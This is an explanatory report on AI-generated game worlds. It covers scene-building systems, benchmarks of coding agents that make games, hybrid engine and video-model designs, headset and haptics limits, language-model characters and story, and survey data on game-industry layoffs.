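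SceneSmith splits the work among a designer, a critic and an orchestrator. The orchestrator decides whether to accept a proposal, ask for changes or go back to an earlier version. Removing the critic cut the cost by 70%, and viewers liked the rooms about equally well, though the rooms held 24% fewer objects.

SceneSmith's other large change is to make most objects on request. An image model draws the object, other models cut it out of the picture and reconstruct it in 3D, and a vision-language model estimates its weight and friction. Cabinets and appliances still come from a library, because Pfaff and colleagues found that generators don't reliably produce working hinges and drawers.

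These improvements make generation slower. *SceneMosaic* (2026) reports that Holodeck takes about three minutes per scene on average, while SceneWeaver, a later system that repeatedly revises its own work, takes more than an hour. It also reports that SceneSmith can be slower than a person editing the scene by hand.

For games, the closest successor is SceneAgent, a system from Tencent and Fudan University (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). To build a night market, one agent session lays out the street. The next session starts afresh, looks up the street's position in a shared record and places stalls along it. A small adapter translates the finished record for a particular engine, so a studio that changes engines can keep the method and much of the stored design knowledge. In a blind test with 51 people, SceneAgent had win rates of 78.2% to 89.4% against five rival systems, with ties counted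 as half a win. The participants judged pictures, which may not reveal whether a stall blocks the player's way.

### Splats, meshes and Marble

World Labs, a San Francisco company led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sells a scene generator called Marble, its first product, which opened to everyone in November 2025. Marble makes 3D worlds from text, images, video or rough 3D layouts, and exports them as Gaussian splats, meshes or video, according to World Labs (2025). Users can lay out walls and furniture as plain blocks and describe how they should look, as the news item *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* explains.

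Each splat, a tiny semi-transparent ellipsoid, has a position, size, orientation, color and opacity. To color one pixel, the computer follows the line of sight through the splats, starting with the nearest:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-\alpha_j)$$

$C$ is the pixel's color, $c_i$ is the color of splat $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity along that line. The product is the share of light that gets past the nearer splats. If the nearest splat has a brightness of 0.8 and an opacity of 0.5, it contributes 0.4. A second splat with a brightness of 0.4 and the same opacity contributes 0.1, because the first one blocks half its light. Together they contribute 0.5, and a quarter of the light from anything behind them still gets through.

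Splats reproduce leaves, hair and haze well because they don't need hard edges. But they have no solid surface, so a player would walk through a wall made of them. An ordinary splat's color includes the light that fell on the scene, so a torch carried past the wall doesn't brighten it.

Unlike splats, meshes have surfaces. Marble can export a simplified collider mesh of 100,000 to 200,000 triangles. The game engine displays the splats and uses the mesh, which is invisible, to stop the player at walls. For a mesh that people will see, World Labs offers versions with about 600,000 or a million triangles, which take up to an hour to make. World Labs warns on its help page of holes and floating blobs, especially around thin, transparent or reflective surfaces, so an aquarium, with its glass and water, would be difficult.

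Rosebud, which sells a game-making tool, points out that Marble supplies the place but not the game, so someone still has to write the script for the octopus tank. Rosebud lists a plan with 25 worlds and commercial rights for $35 a month, or $1.40 a world. At list price, the same money buys about 14 seconds of play in Genie 4. But Marble worlds aren't available immediately. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) explains that a program requests a world and receives it later, which suits preparing a level better than adding a room mid-game.

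World Labs introduced a successor to Marble's model in September 2026. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a single model that can produce either explicit 3D scenes or up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path. According to World Labs' home page, the company released the model on November 12 with tools for relighting splats and turning them into meshes. The page also lists a demonstration of Atlas running in real time, so a company known for stored 3D scenes is also working on live exploration.

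Between those two dates, on September 28, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in stock, as Takahashi (2026) reported in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2B*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that designing computing platforms requires a deep understanding of how AI models are changing. Li said AMD would give the team more resources and engineering depth. EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) reported that the sale closed on November 16 and that Li became AMD's chief scientist. Su and Li both talked about research and computing infrastructure, so the price is weak evidence of what generated game scenes are worth.

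### How well coding agents build complete games

The 16% figure comes from Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Code to Playable Systems*. They gave seven combinations of AI model and agent software up to an hour to build each of 50 games from a design document. They set ten games for each of five engines: Unity, Unreal Engine, Godot, Defold and Roblox Studio. A hidden program then played the results with real input, checking, for instance, whether a dash used up one charge and whether a saved game survived a restart.

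Almost all the projects loaded, but only 4% reached the ending, kept their saved state and passed every critical check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65.0 out of 90. The next-best combination used OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and averaged 41.0, so scores are rising quickly.

Engineers directing coding agents took 6 to 14 hours to build each reference version of the same games, and these versions averaged 87.3. Dong and colleagues argue that lack of time doesn't explain the gap, since about nine in ten agent runs stopped before the hour was up. The agents apparently treated their games as finished, though none of the seven combinations used more than 13.3% of its steps to play or look at them.

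An experiment on 15 of the harder games supports this explanation. Dong and colleagues gave three models written instructions and helper scripts for playing through a game, comparing its picture with its internal state, and replaying the affected parts after each repair. With the same time limit, scores rose by 14 to 24 points. Even so, the best of the three reached only 71.6. (GPT-6 Astra wasn't among them.)

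A game can also meet its specification and still be dull. For *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 108 browser games from an empty folder, typically over several hours each. People then played pairs of the games without knowing which model had made which. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often each model's games would beat an average opponent.

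| Model | Working rules and functions (of 100) | 3D presentation (of 100) | Wins with human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 36% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 wrote equally correct games, but people much preferred Astra's. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how the models tested their games. Of Kimi K3's debugging, 63.5% consisted of code checks that didn't render the game. The two OpenAI models mostly built and ran the whole game, which exposes problems such as awkward cameras and attacks that miss. The comparison included only four models, so other differences between them could also explain the preference.

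Menus and transitions were better than the controls in 86% of the games. The agents also rarely used generated 3D models, although they had a tool for making them. Only GPT-6 Astra got any into a playable game, and only in a small share of its builds. A generated octopus may look fine on its own, but someone still has to fix its size, pivot point and the joints that let it move.

Ready-made models avoid some of that work. In November 2026, the game engine company Unity bought Synty Studios to bring Synty's asset library to Unity Spark, an AI platform for creating games (Cartic P, 2026, *Last week's Gaming deals*). Early that year, the consultancy Naavik observed that prompt-to-game tools had already produced hundreds of games, some with elaborate systems, but no breakout hit.

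Coding agents can also reconstruct real places for a physics simulator. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an agent running GPT-6 Astra that turned video of a robot's workspace into a simulated scene with solid objects and working joints, then wrote a program to control the robot there. Running such a program on a real robot is a stricter test of the scene than showing people pictures of it. Ten of 18 tasks succeeded in simulation, and eight of those ten also worked on the real robots.

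### An engine for the facts, a video model for the picture

In mixed designs such as *Matrix-Game 4.0*, an engine keeps the state and a video model draws what the player sees. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) separates renderers from simulators, and in those terms the video model is the renderer and the engine is the simulator. Each frame takes two steps:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1},\, a_t), \qquad x_t \sim p_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, r(s_t),\, c\big)$$

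The engine's code, $f$, computes the new state $s_t$ from the old state and the player's input $a_t$. It then draws a crude picture of that state, $r(s_t)$, perhaps in plain blocks. The video model produces the final frame $x_t$ from the crude picture, the earlier frames $x_{<t}$ and a text description $c$. The sign $\sim$ means the model picks one of many plausible frames.

The finished frame $x_t$ doesn't appear in the formula for the state, so a drawing error can't unlock the octopus tank. Changing $c$ from "a modern aquarium" to "a flooded Victorian station" could give the player a new setting with the same walls, key and lock.

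The engine keeps a detail consistent only if it stores it. If it records a wall but not the mosaic on it, the mosaic may be different when the player comes back, and two players may see different mosaics at the same moment. If the video model draws a sword longer than the block that represents it in the engine, a blow that seems to land will miss. Even with an engine, the video model still has to generate every frame, which takes a lot of computing power.

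### The routes compared

| | Frame-by-frame | Scene-and-code | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Details change within about a minute, even in systems with spatial memory | Everything the engine saves stays the same | Stored shapes stay, but painted details can change |
| Rules | The model imitates them from footage | Code enforces them, if the code works | Code enforces them, but the picture may contradict them |
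| Cost per hour of play | $363 for Genie 4 at list price, or about ten cents of electricity for a small model on a home computer | Mostly electricity, after a one-time cost for building | The video model's cost plus a little for the engine |
| Visual range | Very wide, including smoke, water and crowds | Limited to the available models, materials and effects | Wide, within the shapes the engine supplies |
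| Editability | Typed requests, with no exact values to adjust | People can change any object, number or line of code | Exact for layout and rules, approximate for appearance |
| Speed of change during play | One to two seconds for a typed request in Genie 4 | Immediate if a script already covers it, otherwise minutes for a room and hours for a game | Potentially seconds for a new look, but new rules still need code |

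Supporters of frame-by-frame generation value its openness. A player can ask for an octopus even if nobody has planned for one, modeled its skin or given it joints. Naavik doubts that Google's Genie could ever replace a game engine, but accepts that many more ideas become worth trying once anyone can sketch a world from imagination. It also thinks such worlds may find an audience as a new medium that people share like videos, without ever becoming games in the usual sense.

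The argument for scenes and code is that they last. World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) compares 3D scenes to software. Once a language model has written a program, ordinary computers can run it and people can edit it without the model. A generated scene can likewise pass between people, engines and AI tools. Rubloff's *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model* contrasts Marble's stable scenes with generators that reinvent the geometry whenever the viewer moves. Naavik adds that players invest time in games because actions have predictable outcomes and progress lasts.

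The heads of two engine companies expect the approaches to merge. According to Naavik, Tim Sweeney of Epic, which makes Unreal Engine, predicts "constant leapfrogging between engine-centric AI and world-model-centric AI" until the two come together. Matthew Bromberg of Unity wants world models to help make places and objects faster, and Unity to turn those into reliable products. Both men's companies sell engines, but the *State World Models* test supports their view. Its video model followed the rules far more often once a program tracked the facts.

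For a game that players return to for months, scenes and code are the safer choice today, and a video model is an optional and expensive way to improve the picture. Frame-by-frame generation is already better for a few minutes in a place that nobody has planned. A holodeck would need both methods, and building the scenes is the harder part to speed up. A video model could perhaps keep the player occupied in a corridor while agents build the next room, but Holodeck takes three minutes to build a scene, so the player would have to stay in the corridor for about that long.

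## What would headsets, talking characters and a lasting story require?

A generated world with solid walls and working locks would still be a picture on a flat screen. To surround the player, a world model would have to produce about 7.5 times as many frames as Genie 4 does and respond to head movements much faster. Talking characters are further along. People can already buy headset games built around them, though the conversations are short and often formulaic. Story is the least developed. Language models can improvise one, but nobody has a reliable way to make its third hour follow from its first while the player acts freely.

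### Presence and the moving head

Presence is the feeling of being inside a virtual place, even when you know it isn't real. In 2009 the computer scientist Mel Slater divided it into two illusions: that you are in the place, and that what happens there is really happening. A headset can create the illusion of place with an empty room, as long as the view changes correctly when the player turns or leans. The illusion that events are real also requires the world to respond to the player, for example by having a stranger look up when the player walks in.

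Delay weakens presence, the feeling of being in the virtual place. Michael Meehan and colleagues (2003) led volunteers from an ordinary virtual room into one designed to frighten them. Their heart rates rose more in the frightening room, and they reported more presence, when the picture lagged their head movements by about 50 milliseconds than when it lagged by about 90. *Generated Reality* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay that people can't perceive at under 20 milliseconds.

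A headset also needs a separate picture for each eye, because the brain judges depth partly from the small differences between them. *MetaSapiens v2* (2026) gives 75 to 90 frames a second as the rate for a smooth experience. At 90, compared with a single stream of 24 frames a second, that makes

$$\frac{2 \times 90}{24} = 7.5$$

times as many frames. Sharper frames would add to the work. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a generator of 360-degree video, enlarges its output to 4K because headsets need far more resolution than the generator provides.

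The two eyes see nearly the same thing, so a system can reuse much of one picture for the other. In *From Mono to Stereo*, Zhu and Zhou (2026) draw a scene made of splats for one eye, then shift each point sideways according to its distance to make the second view. They fill small gaps from neighboring pixels and redraw only the larger ones. This cut the time for both views by 15.5% to 28.8%. If a video model could save as much, the factor of 7.5 would fall to between 5.3 and 6.3. But Zhu and Zhou tested only static scenes, outside a headset, and a splat scene includes depth information that a video model doesn't automatically produce. Adding the second view to finished video can also be slow. The method in *StereoWorld* (2025) took around six minutes per clip.

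### Shifting an old picture to fit a new view

A server hundreds of miles away can't reliably update the picture within 20 milliseconds of a head movement, but the headset can compensate using a technique called reprojection. The server sends a picture slightly wider than the player's view. Just before displaying it, the headset checks where the head is pointing now and shifts the picture to match.

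Shifting an existing picture to match head movement works best when the head turns. If the picture's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a turn of two degrees moves whatever is at the center by about 35 pixels, whether it is a cup or a mountain. Leaning is harder because the shift depends on distance. If the head moves ten centimeters to the side, something one meter away should shift by 100 pixels and something ten meters away by only 10. The headset therefore needs the distance to everything in the picture, and it has no image of the background that a near object was hiding.

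The spare margin has to widen as the delay grows. Someone who looks around at 100 degrees a second turns 20 to 50 degrees during the 0.2 to 0.5 seconds that Genie 4 reportedly takes to respond. With a delay of 1.4 seconds, they would turn 140 degrees, so the server would have to send most of a panorama.

In the simplest panoramas for headsets, the two virtual eyes sit at fixed points side by side. If the player turns to face right, one point is now behind the other, and the depth is wrong. *EPIC* corrects this by moving the pair of eyes around a small circle and taking each column of the picture from the position that faces it.

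Reprojection can only rearrange what the server has already drawn. It can keep a jar in place as the player looks around, but the player won't see the lid turn until the model has generated a frame that shows it.

### A world model inside a headset

Xie and colleagues connected a world model to a Meta Quest 3 headset. The headset tracks the head's position and direction, the position of each wrist and 20 joint angles per hand. It sends this data to a server, where a model with 5 billion parameters generates video on a single H100 chip.

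The model receives a drawing of each hand's skeleton as the player would see it, which shows where the fingers belong in the picture. The drawing is ambiguous when fingers overlap or point away from the player, so the model also receives the joint angles and wrist position as numbers.

Eleven people tried to push a green button, open a jar and turn a steering wheel, with eight seconds for each attempt. They succeeded in 47 of 66 attempts (71.2%). In a comparison version, where the model received head movements and a written instruction but no hand data, the success rate was 3%. Participants rated their control at 4.21 out of 7 with hand tracking and 1.74 without. These results show that hand tracking works, but the comparison version was easy to beat because players couldn't influence the hands at all.

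The system ran at 11 frames a second with a delay of 1.4 seconds, 70 times the target. Most of that delay came from generating 12 frames at a time. The picture also deteriorated after a few seconds, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that its resolution and stereo are far behind ordinary virtual reality.

Hand control now takes less computation. *LynnReal-Hand* (2026), an open model from November, needs only three denoising steps per chunk. It scores 92.5 for matching the intended hand shapes, compared with 93.0 for the slower version. *Hand2World* (2026) addresses the problem that players move their hands through empty air. So the model has to work out where the fingers would touch an object, what the object would do, and which parts of the hand it would hide.

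### Touching and walking

*Immersive Multimedia Communication* (2025), a survey of streaming to headsets, lists touch feedback as a common feature, alongside voice and the tracking of heads, hands and eyes. This feedback is usually just a vibration, so players still don't feel the object in their hand. Gloves with brakes or motors can stop the fingers at the surface of a virtual cup, and ultrasound can press faintly on bare skin.

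None of these can stop a player's arm. A glove pushes only against the hand inside it, so the player can still move that hand through a virtual table. Stopping the arm requires something supported by the floor or a wall, such as a robot arm or a real table placed where the virtual one appears.

*Star Trek* solves this with force fields, and physics offers no known equivalent. Light does exert pressure, but very little. A beam of power $P$ that a surface absorbs pushes with a force

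$$F = \frac{P}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A push of one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, would take 300 megawatts, and the beam would destroy the hand.

Walking is easier to imitate. Virtuix's Omni One holds the player in a harness above a slippery dish, and their feet slide back to the middle after each step. In October 2026 the news site UploadVR reported that Virtuix would bundle it with Meta's Quest headsets. A program can also rotate the scene slightly as someone walks, so that they follow a curve but think they are walking straight. Frank Steinicke and colleagues (2010) estimated that people don't notice if the curve has a radius of at least 22 meters. That requires a hall 44 meters across, much larger than the fictional holodeck, which measures about six.

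The inner ear is harder to fool. A player on a treadmill feels no acceleration when the scene speeds up. A tilting platform can use gravity to imitate some of that acceleration, but nobody can feel weightless for long in a room on the ground.

### How a character can remember

In most games, writers script the dialogue of non-player characters, the ones the computer controls. The player picks from a few lines, and each leads to a prepared reply. Joon Sung Park and colleagues introduced an influential alternative in *Generative Agents* (2023). They filled a small simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model and gave each one a written record of everything it had observed.

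The record soon becomes too long to use in full, so the program scores every memory $m$ and gives the model the best ones:

$$\text{score}(m) = \text{recency}(m) + \text{importance}(m) + \text{relevance}(m)$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the character last used the memory. The language model rates each event's importance when it happens, with brushing one's teeth at the bottom of the scale and a breakup near the top. Relevance measures how closely the memory's meaning matches the current situation. Suppose the player returned a blacksmith's stolen hammer yesterday and now asks for a discount. The memory of the hammer might score 0.89 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.39, while the memory of this morning's breakfast scores 0.99 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.19, so the blacksmith's reply takes the hammer into account.

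Two further steps build on these memories. In reflection, the model draws conclusions from recent events, such as "this stranger can be trusted", and stores them as new memories. In planning, it sketches the character's day, divides it into hours and then minutes, and revises the plan when something unexpected happens.

Park and colleagues gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the news spread to 12 others through conversation, and five of the 12 guests she had invited turned up. A hundred people ranked the characters' answers to interview questions and found the full system more believable than either versions without reflection, planning or memory or people hired to play the same characters. The characters sometimes embellished what they remembered, and they were unusually polite and cooperative.

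Few later systems adopted the whole design. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on such characters and found that only 31% of the systems had long-term memory and 38% had reflection. Replies took between 2.6 and 15 seconds, whereas people in conversation typically answer within a fraction of a second. One system avoids the wait by having the model write several versions of each reply before the game ships, but players can then hear only what was prepared in advance, as in older games.

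### What players made of talking characters

Letting players say anything doesn't necessarily make a game better. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 130 people to one of two versions of a game about organizing a campus festival. Half chose from prepared lines. The other half wrote to the characters in their own words, and a language model answered. In one task, players had to befriend a student. The model wrote the student's replies and proposed changes to a friendship score, which started at 20 and had to reach 100.

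Players with the language model felt freer but reported more mental effort and less trust in the system. Much of the effort came from working out what to say and not knowing how the character would react. Overall enjoyment didn't differ significantly, though Hsu and colleagues warn that their measure of it was only borderline reliable. The two versions differed in how players communicated and in where the replies came from, so the experiment can't separate the burden of writing from the quality of the answers. GPT-4.1-mini, which generated most of the dialogue, was a small model even by 2025 standards.

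Commercial games suggest that talking characters can sustain a short game. In *Stellar Cafe*, which AstroBeam released for Quest headsets in December 2025, the player has to persuade nine robots to attend a party. UploadVR's *Stellar Cafe Review* found their personalities and voices better than those in most virtual reality games. The reviewer played three encounters twice, taking very different approaches, and got different responses. But the robot barista delivered a drink and then announced that it would be ready soon, and the game registered a glance around the room as a shake of the head.

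Road to VR's *‘Stellar Cafe’ Hands-on* reports that the robots' replies followed a formula: a summary of what the player had just said, some praise, and a generic question. But Gaming Nexus' *Stellar Cafe* describes a final party where the robots took turns mentioning earlier conversations, so they did retain something. The game lasts about two hours, so it doesn't test whether a character can stay consistent for months.

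*Fabula Rasa*, which the studio Arvore scheduled for November 12, 2026, uses a similar structure. The player is a prisoner in a cage above a monster pit and has to talk nine townsfolk into helping (Johnson, 2026, *Fabula Rasa Is An Interactive Improv-Driven Experience Coming To Quest In November*). Arvore consulted improv comedians on the characters.

These games run on ordinary engines and use a language model for the dialogue, whereas Genie 4 generates speech along with the picture. Google DeepMind says its characters can speak directly with the user. Gangwar reports that they can also talk to one another and that their dialogue adapts as the scene changes. Google DeepMind lists audio accuracy as an unsolved problem. Sessions also last only a minute or two, and users can't return to a world, so characters have no time to form relationships that develop over a story.

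### The player's freedom and the author's plot

*Stellar Cafe* and *Fabula Rasa* both set a fixed goal and let the player choose only how to reach it. That works for a short comedy, but conflicts between the player's freedom and the plot are harder to avoid in a longer story.

In *Hamlet on the Holodeck*, Murray defines agency as the satisfaction of taking meaningful actions and seeing their results. Agency doesn't depend on how much the player does, since a chess player makes few moves but each one changes the game. A story that gives the player agency therefore has to change when the player acts, which can ruin the author's plan.

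Suppose a mystery depends on a butler revealing a secret will in the third hour, but the player pushes him off a cliff in the fifth minute. The game can prevent the death, for example by putting a railing along the cliff, but players soon notice when every important character is invulnerable. It can repair the plot by having a maid find the will in a drawer. Or it can drop the will and let a different story develop, though that story may never reach a satisfying end.

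Authors can't write every version of a branching story. With three choices at each of ten points, a story has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths. Most games therefore let the branches rejoin, so many choices make little difference.

In *Façade*, which Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern released in 2005 after about five years of work, the player visits Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage is failing, and can type anything to them. The program interprets each line as one of a small set of acts, such as agreeing, criticizing or flirting. A drama manager, a program that steers the plot, then chooses the next short piece of drama, called a beat. It chooses among beats that make sense after what has happened, and favors those that bring the tension close to a planned curve. If the tension needs to rise, Trip might bring up an old quarrel, in a version that depends on whose side the player has taken.

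The resulting story has a dramatic structure but still responds to the player. However, Mateas and Stern had to write every beat of the roughly 20-minute play in advance, and the program often misinterpreted what people typed.

*AI Dungeon*, which Nick Walton released in 2019, had the opposite problem. A language model, GPT-2, continued whatever the player typed, so nobody had to write the plot. But GPT-2 could use only 1,024 tokens of text at a time, or roughly 750 words, so a companion who died in one scene could reappear alive in a later one. The developers added a box for facts the model should keep using, but players had to write and update them themselves.

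### Language models as game masters

In tabletop games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, a human game master resolves this conflict during play by inventing consequences and steering the group back toward a plot. Researchers have tried language models in this role. *FIREBALL* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) collected nearly 25,000 sessions from the chat service Discord, along with records of the game's state. Models that received the state wrote better text, according to both automatic scores and human judges. In *CALYPSO*, a related 2023 study with 71 players and game masters, the model only assisted the game masters, who read some of its descriptions aloud and developed others into ideas of their own.

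*You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song et al., 2024) let the model call ordinary program functions for tasks such as updating the game's records. This improved both the storytelling and the consistency of those records. *Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative* (Peng et al., 2024) measured freedom more directly. It had 28 people play a text mystery, turned the logs into a graph of story events and counted the events the designers hadn't planned. Players found new strategies and storylines.

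These studies measure the quality of a passage, the accuracy of the records or the number of new events. A story could do well on all three without its events building toward anything. The models they used are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and forgetting is much less of a problem now. Three hours of continuous talk at 150 words a minute comes to 27,000 words, which fits easily into the context window of a leading language model.

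Such a window doesn't determine which of those words should matter later. A novelist can decide on the ending, then go back and add a locked drawer to chapter one. A live system has to show the drawer before anyone knows whether the player will return to the house. It could plan an ending and keep revising it, as a good game master does, but researchers have no quick way to tell whether one planner does this better than another. A person can compare two video clips in seconds. Comparing two planners on a three-hour story, with 50 players for each, takes 300 hours of play, and the players may still disagree about what made the story good.

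### Engineering problems and open ones

Most of what headsets need is engineering, because the targets are clear and there are known ways to approach them. Xie and colleagues' system would have to go from 11 frames a second to 180 and cut its delay from 1.4 seconds to 0.02. They call this an enormous challenge, especially on a computer small enough to wear, but researchers working on video models are already trying to solve most of it. Making characters reply faster and storing their memories between sessions are similar problems.

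Mian and colleagues list six barriers to selling such characters in a large game: delay, quality testing, the cost of serving many players, synchronization between players, age ratings and translation. Cost and delay should fall as models improve. Testing is a harder problem, because a studio can check every line of a script but not every conversation that a million players might have. It can sample conversations and block known faults, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that a character will say something unacceptable.

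Nobody knows how to build two parts of the holodeck. One is solid touch in an empty room, because even a very fast computer would have no way to push on the player's body. The other is a long story that lets the player act freely and still has a coherent ending. Human game masters can do this, at least for a few friends around a table, but nobody has turned what they do into a procedure that a program can follow or a score that a model can train on.

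## Will generated worlds put game developers out of work?

Generated worlds have probably put few game developers out of work so far, because they can't yet replace most of what developers make. Ordinary AI tools are a more immediate threat. They have already reduced demand for some freelance writing, coding and image work, and some game workers say their employers replaced them with AI. But the industry's wave of layoffs has older causes, and companies seldom mention AI when they explain their cuts. A third of the people in a November 2026 industry survey had lost a job within the previous two years, but it is unclear how many of those losses were due to AI.

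### Four routes to a lost job

AI could cost developers work in several ways, and each would leave different traces.

| Route | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools replace tasks | A studio stops buying concept sketches because a model makes them | Paid work shrinks faster in exposed tasks than in similar tasks that AI does badly |
| Smaller teams make the same game | Nine people do what ten used to do | Games of the same size and quality take fewer hours of work |
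| Players' time moves | People spend their evenings in generated worlds and buy fewer games | The same players add hours in generated worlds and cut hours in other games |
| Investors act on expectations | A publisher loses its funding and cancels a project | Money leaves the companies that look most exposed, before AI can do their work |

The effect of smaller teams depends on how much more each worker produces and on what studios do with the saving. Naavik, the games consultancy, puts the productivity gain at 10 to 15% for each of many small uses in programming, art, design and writing. If output per worker rises by a share $g$, then

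$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = \frac{Q_1/Q_0}{1+g}$$

where $L_0$ and $L_1$ are the number of workers before and after, and $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are the amount of game they make. With a gain of 12.5% and no change in output, a studio of 100 needs only 89 people. If it makes 12.5% more game, it needs all 100. Pessimists assume that $Q$ stays put, and optimists assume that it grows faster than $g$.

Players have hardly begun to shift their time from conventional games to generated worlds. Genie 4's limit of 1,000 two-minute sessions a day gives all of a developer's players a combined 33 hours of play. A small conventional game with 1,000 players who each play for an hour a day provides thirty times as much. Even if generated worlds become popular, people might play in them instead of watching videos, so researchers couldn't tell from total playing time whether conventional games were losing players' time.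 They would have to follow the same people over time.

### A third of respondents laid off

The best-known figures come from a survey by the organizers of the Game Developers Conference (GDC), a yearly industry gathering in San Francisco. They published *State of the Game Industry* (2026) in November with the research firm Omdia. *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that more than 2,600 people in 69 countries answered. The survey has two 2026 editions because GDC moved its publication from early in the year to the end. GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views* reports that people filled in the earlier edition between November 4 and December 5, 2025. The public could not yet try Project Genie at that time.

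| | January 2026 edition | November 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lived in the United States | 54% | 63% |
| Lost a job in a layoff in the past two years | 28% | 34% |
| Of those, had found no new job | 48% | 54% |
| Used generative AI at work | 36% | 40% |
| Called its effect on the industry negative | 52% | 55% |
| Called its effect mixed | 30% | 35% |
| Called its effect positive | 7% | 8% |

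The January figures are from GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry*. The November figures are from two GamesRadar+ news reports, *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years* and *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*.

The wording of the questions limits what we can conclude from the answers. The January edition included the question "Do you use generative AI tools as part of your job?" Someone who drafts emails with ChatGPT would answer yes, and so would someone who generates whole levels. Another question was about the impact people think generative AI "is having on the game industry". Respondents could have been thinking of the flood of cheap games, the energy use or the copyright disputes as well as jobs, so a "negative" answer doesn't necessarily mean that they expect to be replaced.

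GDC also didn't draw a random sample. It redesigned the survey for January, warned against comparing the results with earlier years, and said reliable comparisons would have to wait until 2027. One known difference is that the November edition had a larger share of Americans, who lose their jobs more often. In that edition, 39% of Americans had been laid off, against 26% of everyone else. With January's share of Americans, the November figure would have been 33% instead of 34%, so the change in nationality accounts for about one point of the six-point rise.

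Job losses appear to have become more common in the past year. In November, about 23% of all respondents had lost a job within the past 12 months, up from 17% in January and 11% in the 2025 edition. That 23% made up 68% of those who had lost a job in the past two years.

3DM's *2026年全球游戏行业裁员岗位达10977个 已超过2025年全年* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from ASGC, a tracker of announced cuts: more than 15,000 game jobs cut in 2024, 9,197 in 2025 and 10,977 in 2026 by early November. By this count 2025 was much better than 2024, while GDC's respondents reported it as much worse. Trackers miss small and unannounced cuts, and people who have just lost a job may be more likely to answer a survey about layoffs. In both sources, 2026 has been worse than 2025.

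Finding new work has become harder too. According to *遊戲開發者大會報告* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the November survey, 21% of respondents were without work, up from 13%. Of the laid-off people still looking, 27% had sent at least 100 applications.

### Who uses AI, and who loses their job

In the January survey, business staff used generative AI far more than most (58%), but only 8% of people in business operations and services had lost a job in the past year, the lowest share of any group. Game designers and writers had the highest share, 20%. If AI were simply replacing the people whose tasks it does, layoffs should be heaviest where the tools are used most, and these figures don't fit that pattern. The survey can't rule out that designers are losing work to AI used by others in their company.

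Opinions of AI also vary by job, and people who decide on hiring tend to view it more favorably than the people they hire. Among artists, 64% called its effect negative, as did 63% of designers and writers and 59% of programmers. Executives and business staff were the most favorable, though only 19% of each group called the effect positive. The tools were used by 47% of upper management, compared with 29% of ordinary staff.

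林 reports that in November, AI use was highest at studios that make only mobile games (70%) and among teams that make free-to-play games (58%). These games need a constant supply of small new levels, events and advertisements. Naavik thinks AI has so far changed mobile advertising the most, where companies want throwaway images in bulk.

Of the respondents who used AI, 73% used it for research or brainstorming and 56% for writing or debugging code, but only 8% for final art and other assets. Since 40% of respondents used AI at all, that 8% is roughly 3% of the whole sample. Several respondents worried that people would lose skills they no longer practice. This could hurt beginners most, because they learn the trade partly by doing research, rough drafts and simple code.

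At least one case of direct replacement has been reported. In July 2025, unnamed staff at King, which makes *Candy Crush Saga*, told the trade site MobileGamer.biz that the company was laying off level designers and writers, and that AI tools those employees had helped build would take over their work. One would expect replacement to start with work like King's, which involves making thousands of short levels for mobile games.

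### What employers blame

GDC asked people affected by layoffs for up to three reasons their company had given. Restructuring was the most common, at 43%, followed by budget cuts and market conditions at 38% each, and canceled projects at 32%. Automation or AI was at 6%, the same share as mergers and as tariffs and other rising costs. These figures come from the January edition, so they describe 2025.

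The 6% doesn't measure jobs lost to AI. The term "restructuring" doesn't specify why a company made cuts, and a manager who expects a model to take over testing may well use it. Managers can also credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since this sounds better to shareholders than having hired too many people. More than 1,200 workers gave GDC their own explanations, which included mismanagement, greed, unrealistic expectations, the wider economy and AI.

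The end of the pandemic boom also contributed to job losses. Players stuck at home in 2020 and 2021 spent heavily on games, and companies hired staff and bought studios as though this would last. One programmer in India told GDC that leaders had failed to see that the boom "was not permanent". When spending fell in 2022, studios still had large staffs working on games planned for a bigger market.

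Interest rates rose at about the same time. The US central bank's rate went from near zero in early 2022 to over 5% in 2023, and higher rates matter a great deal to a business that spends for years before it earns anything. If a publisher expects a game to bring in $300 million five years from now, that income is worth about $285 million today at an interest rate of 1%, but only $235 million at 5%. The same $250 million project would therefore be worth funding at 1% but not at 5%.

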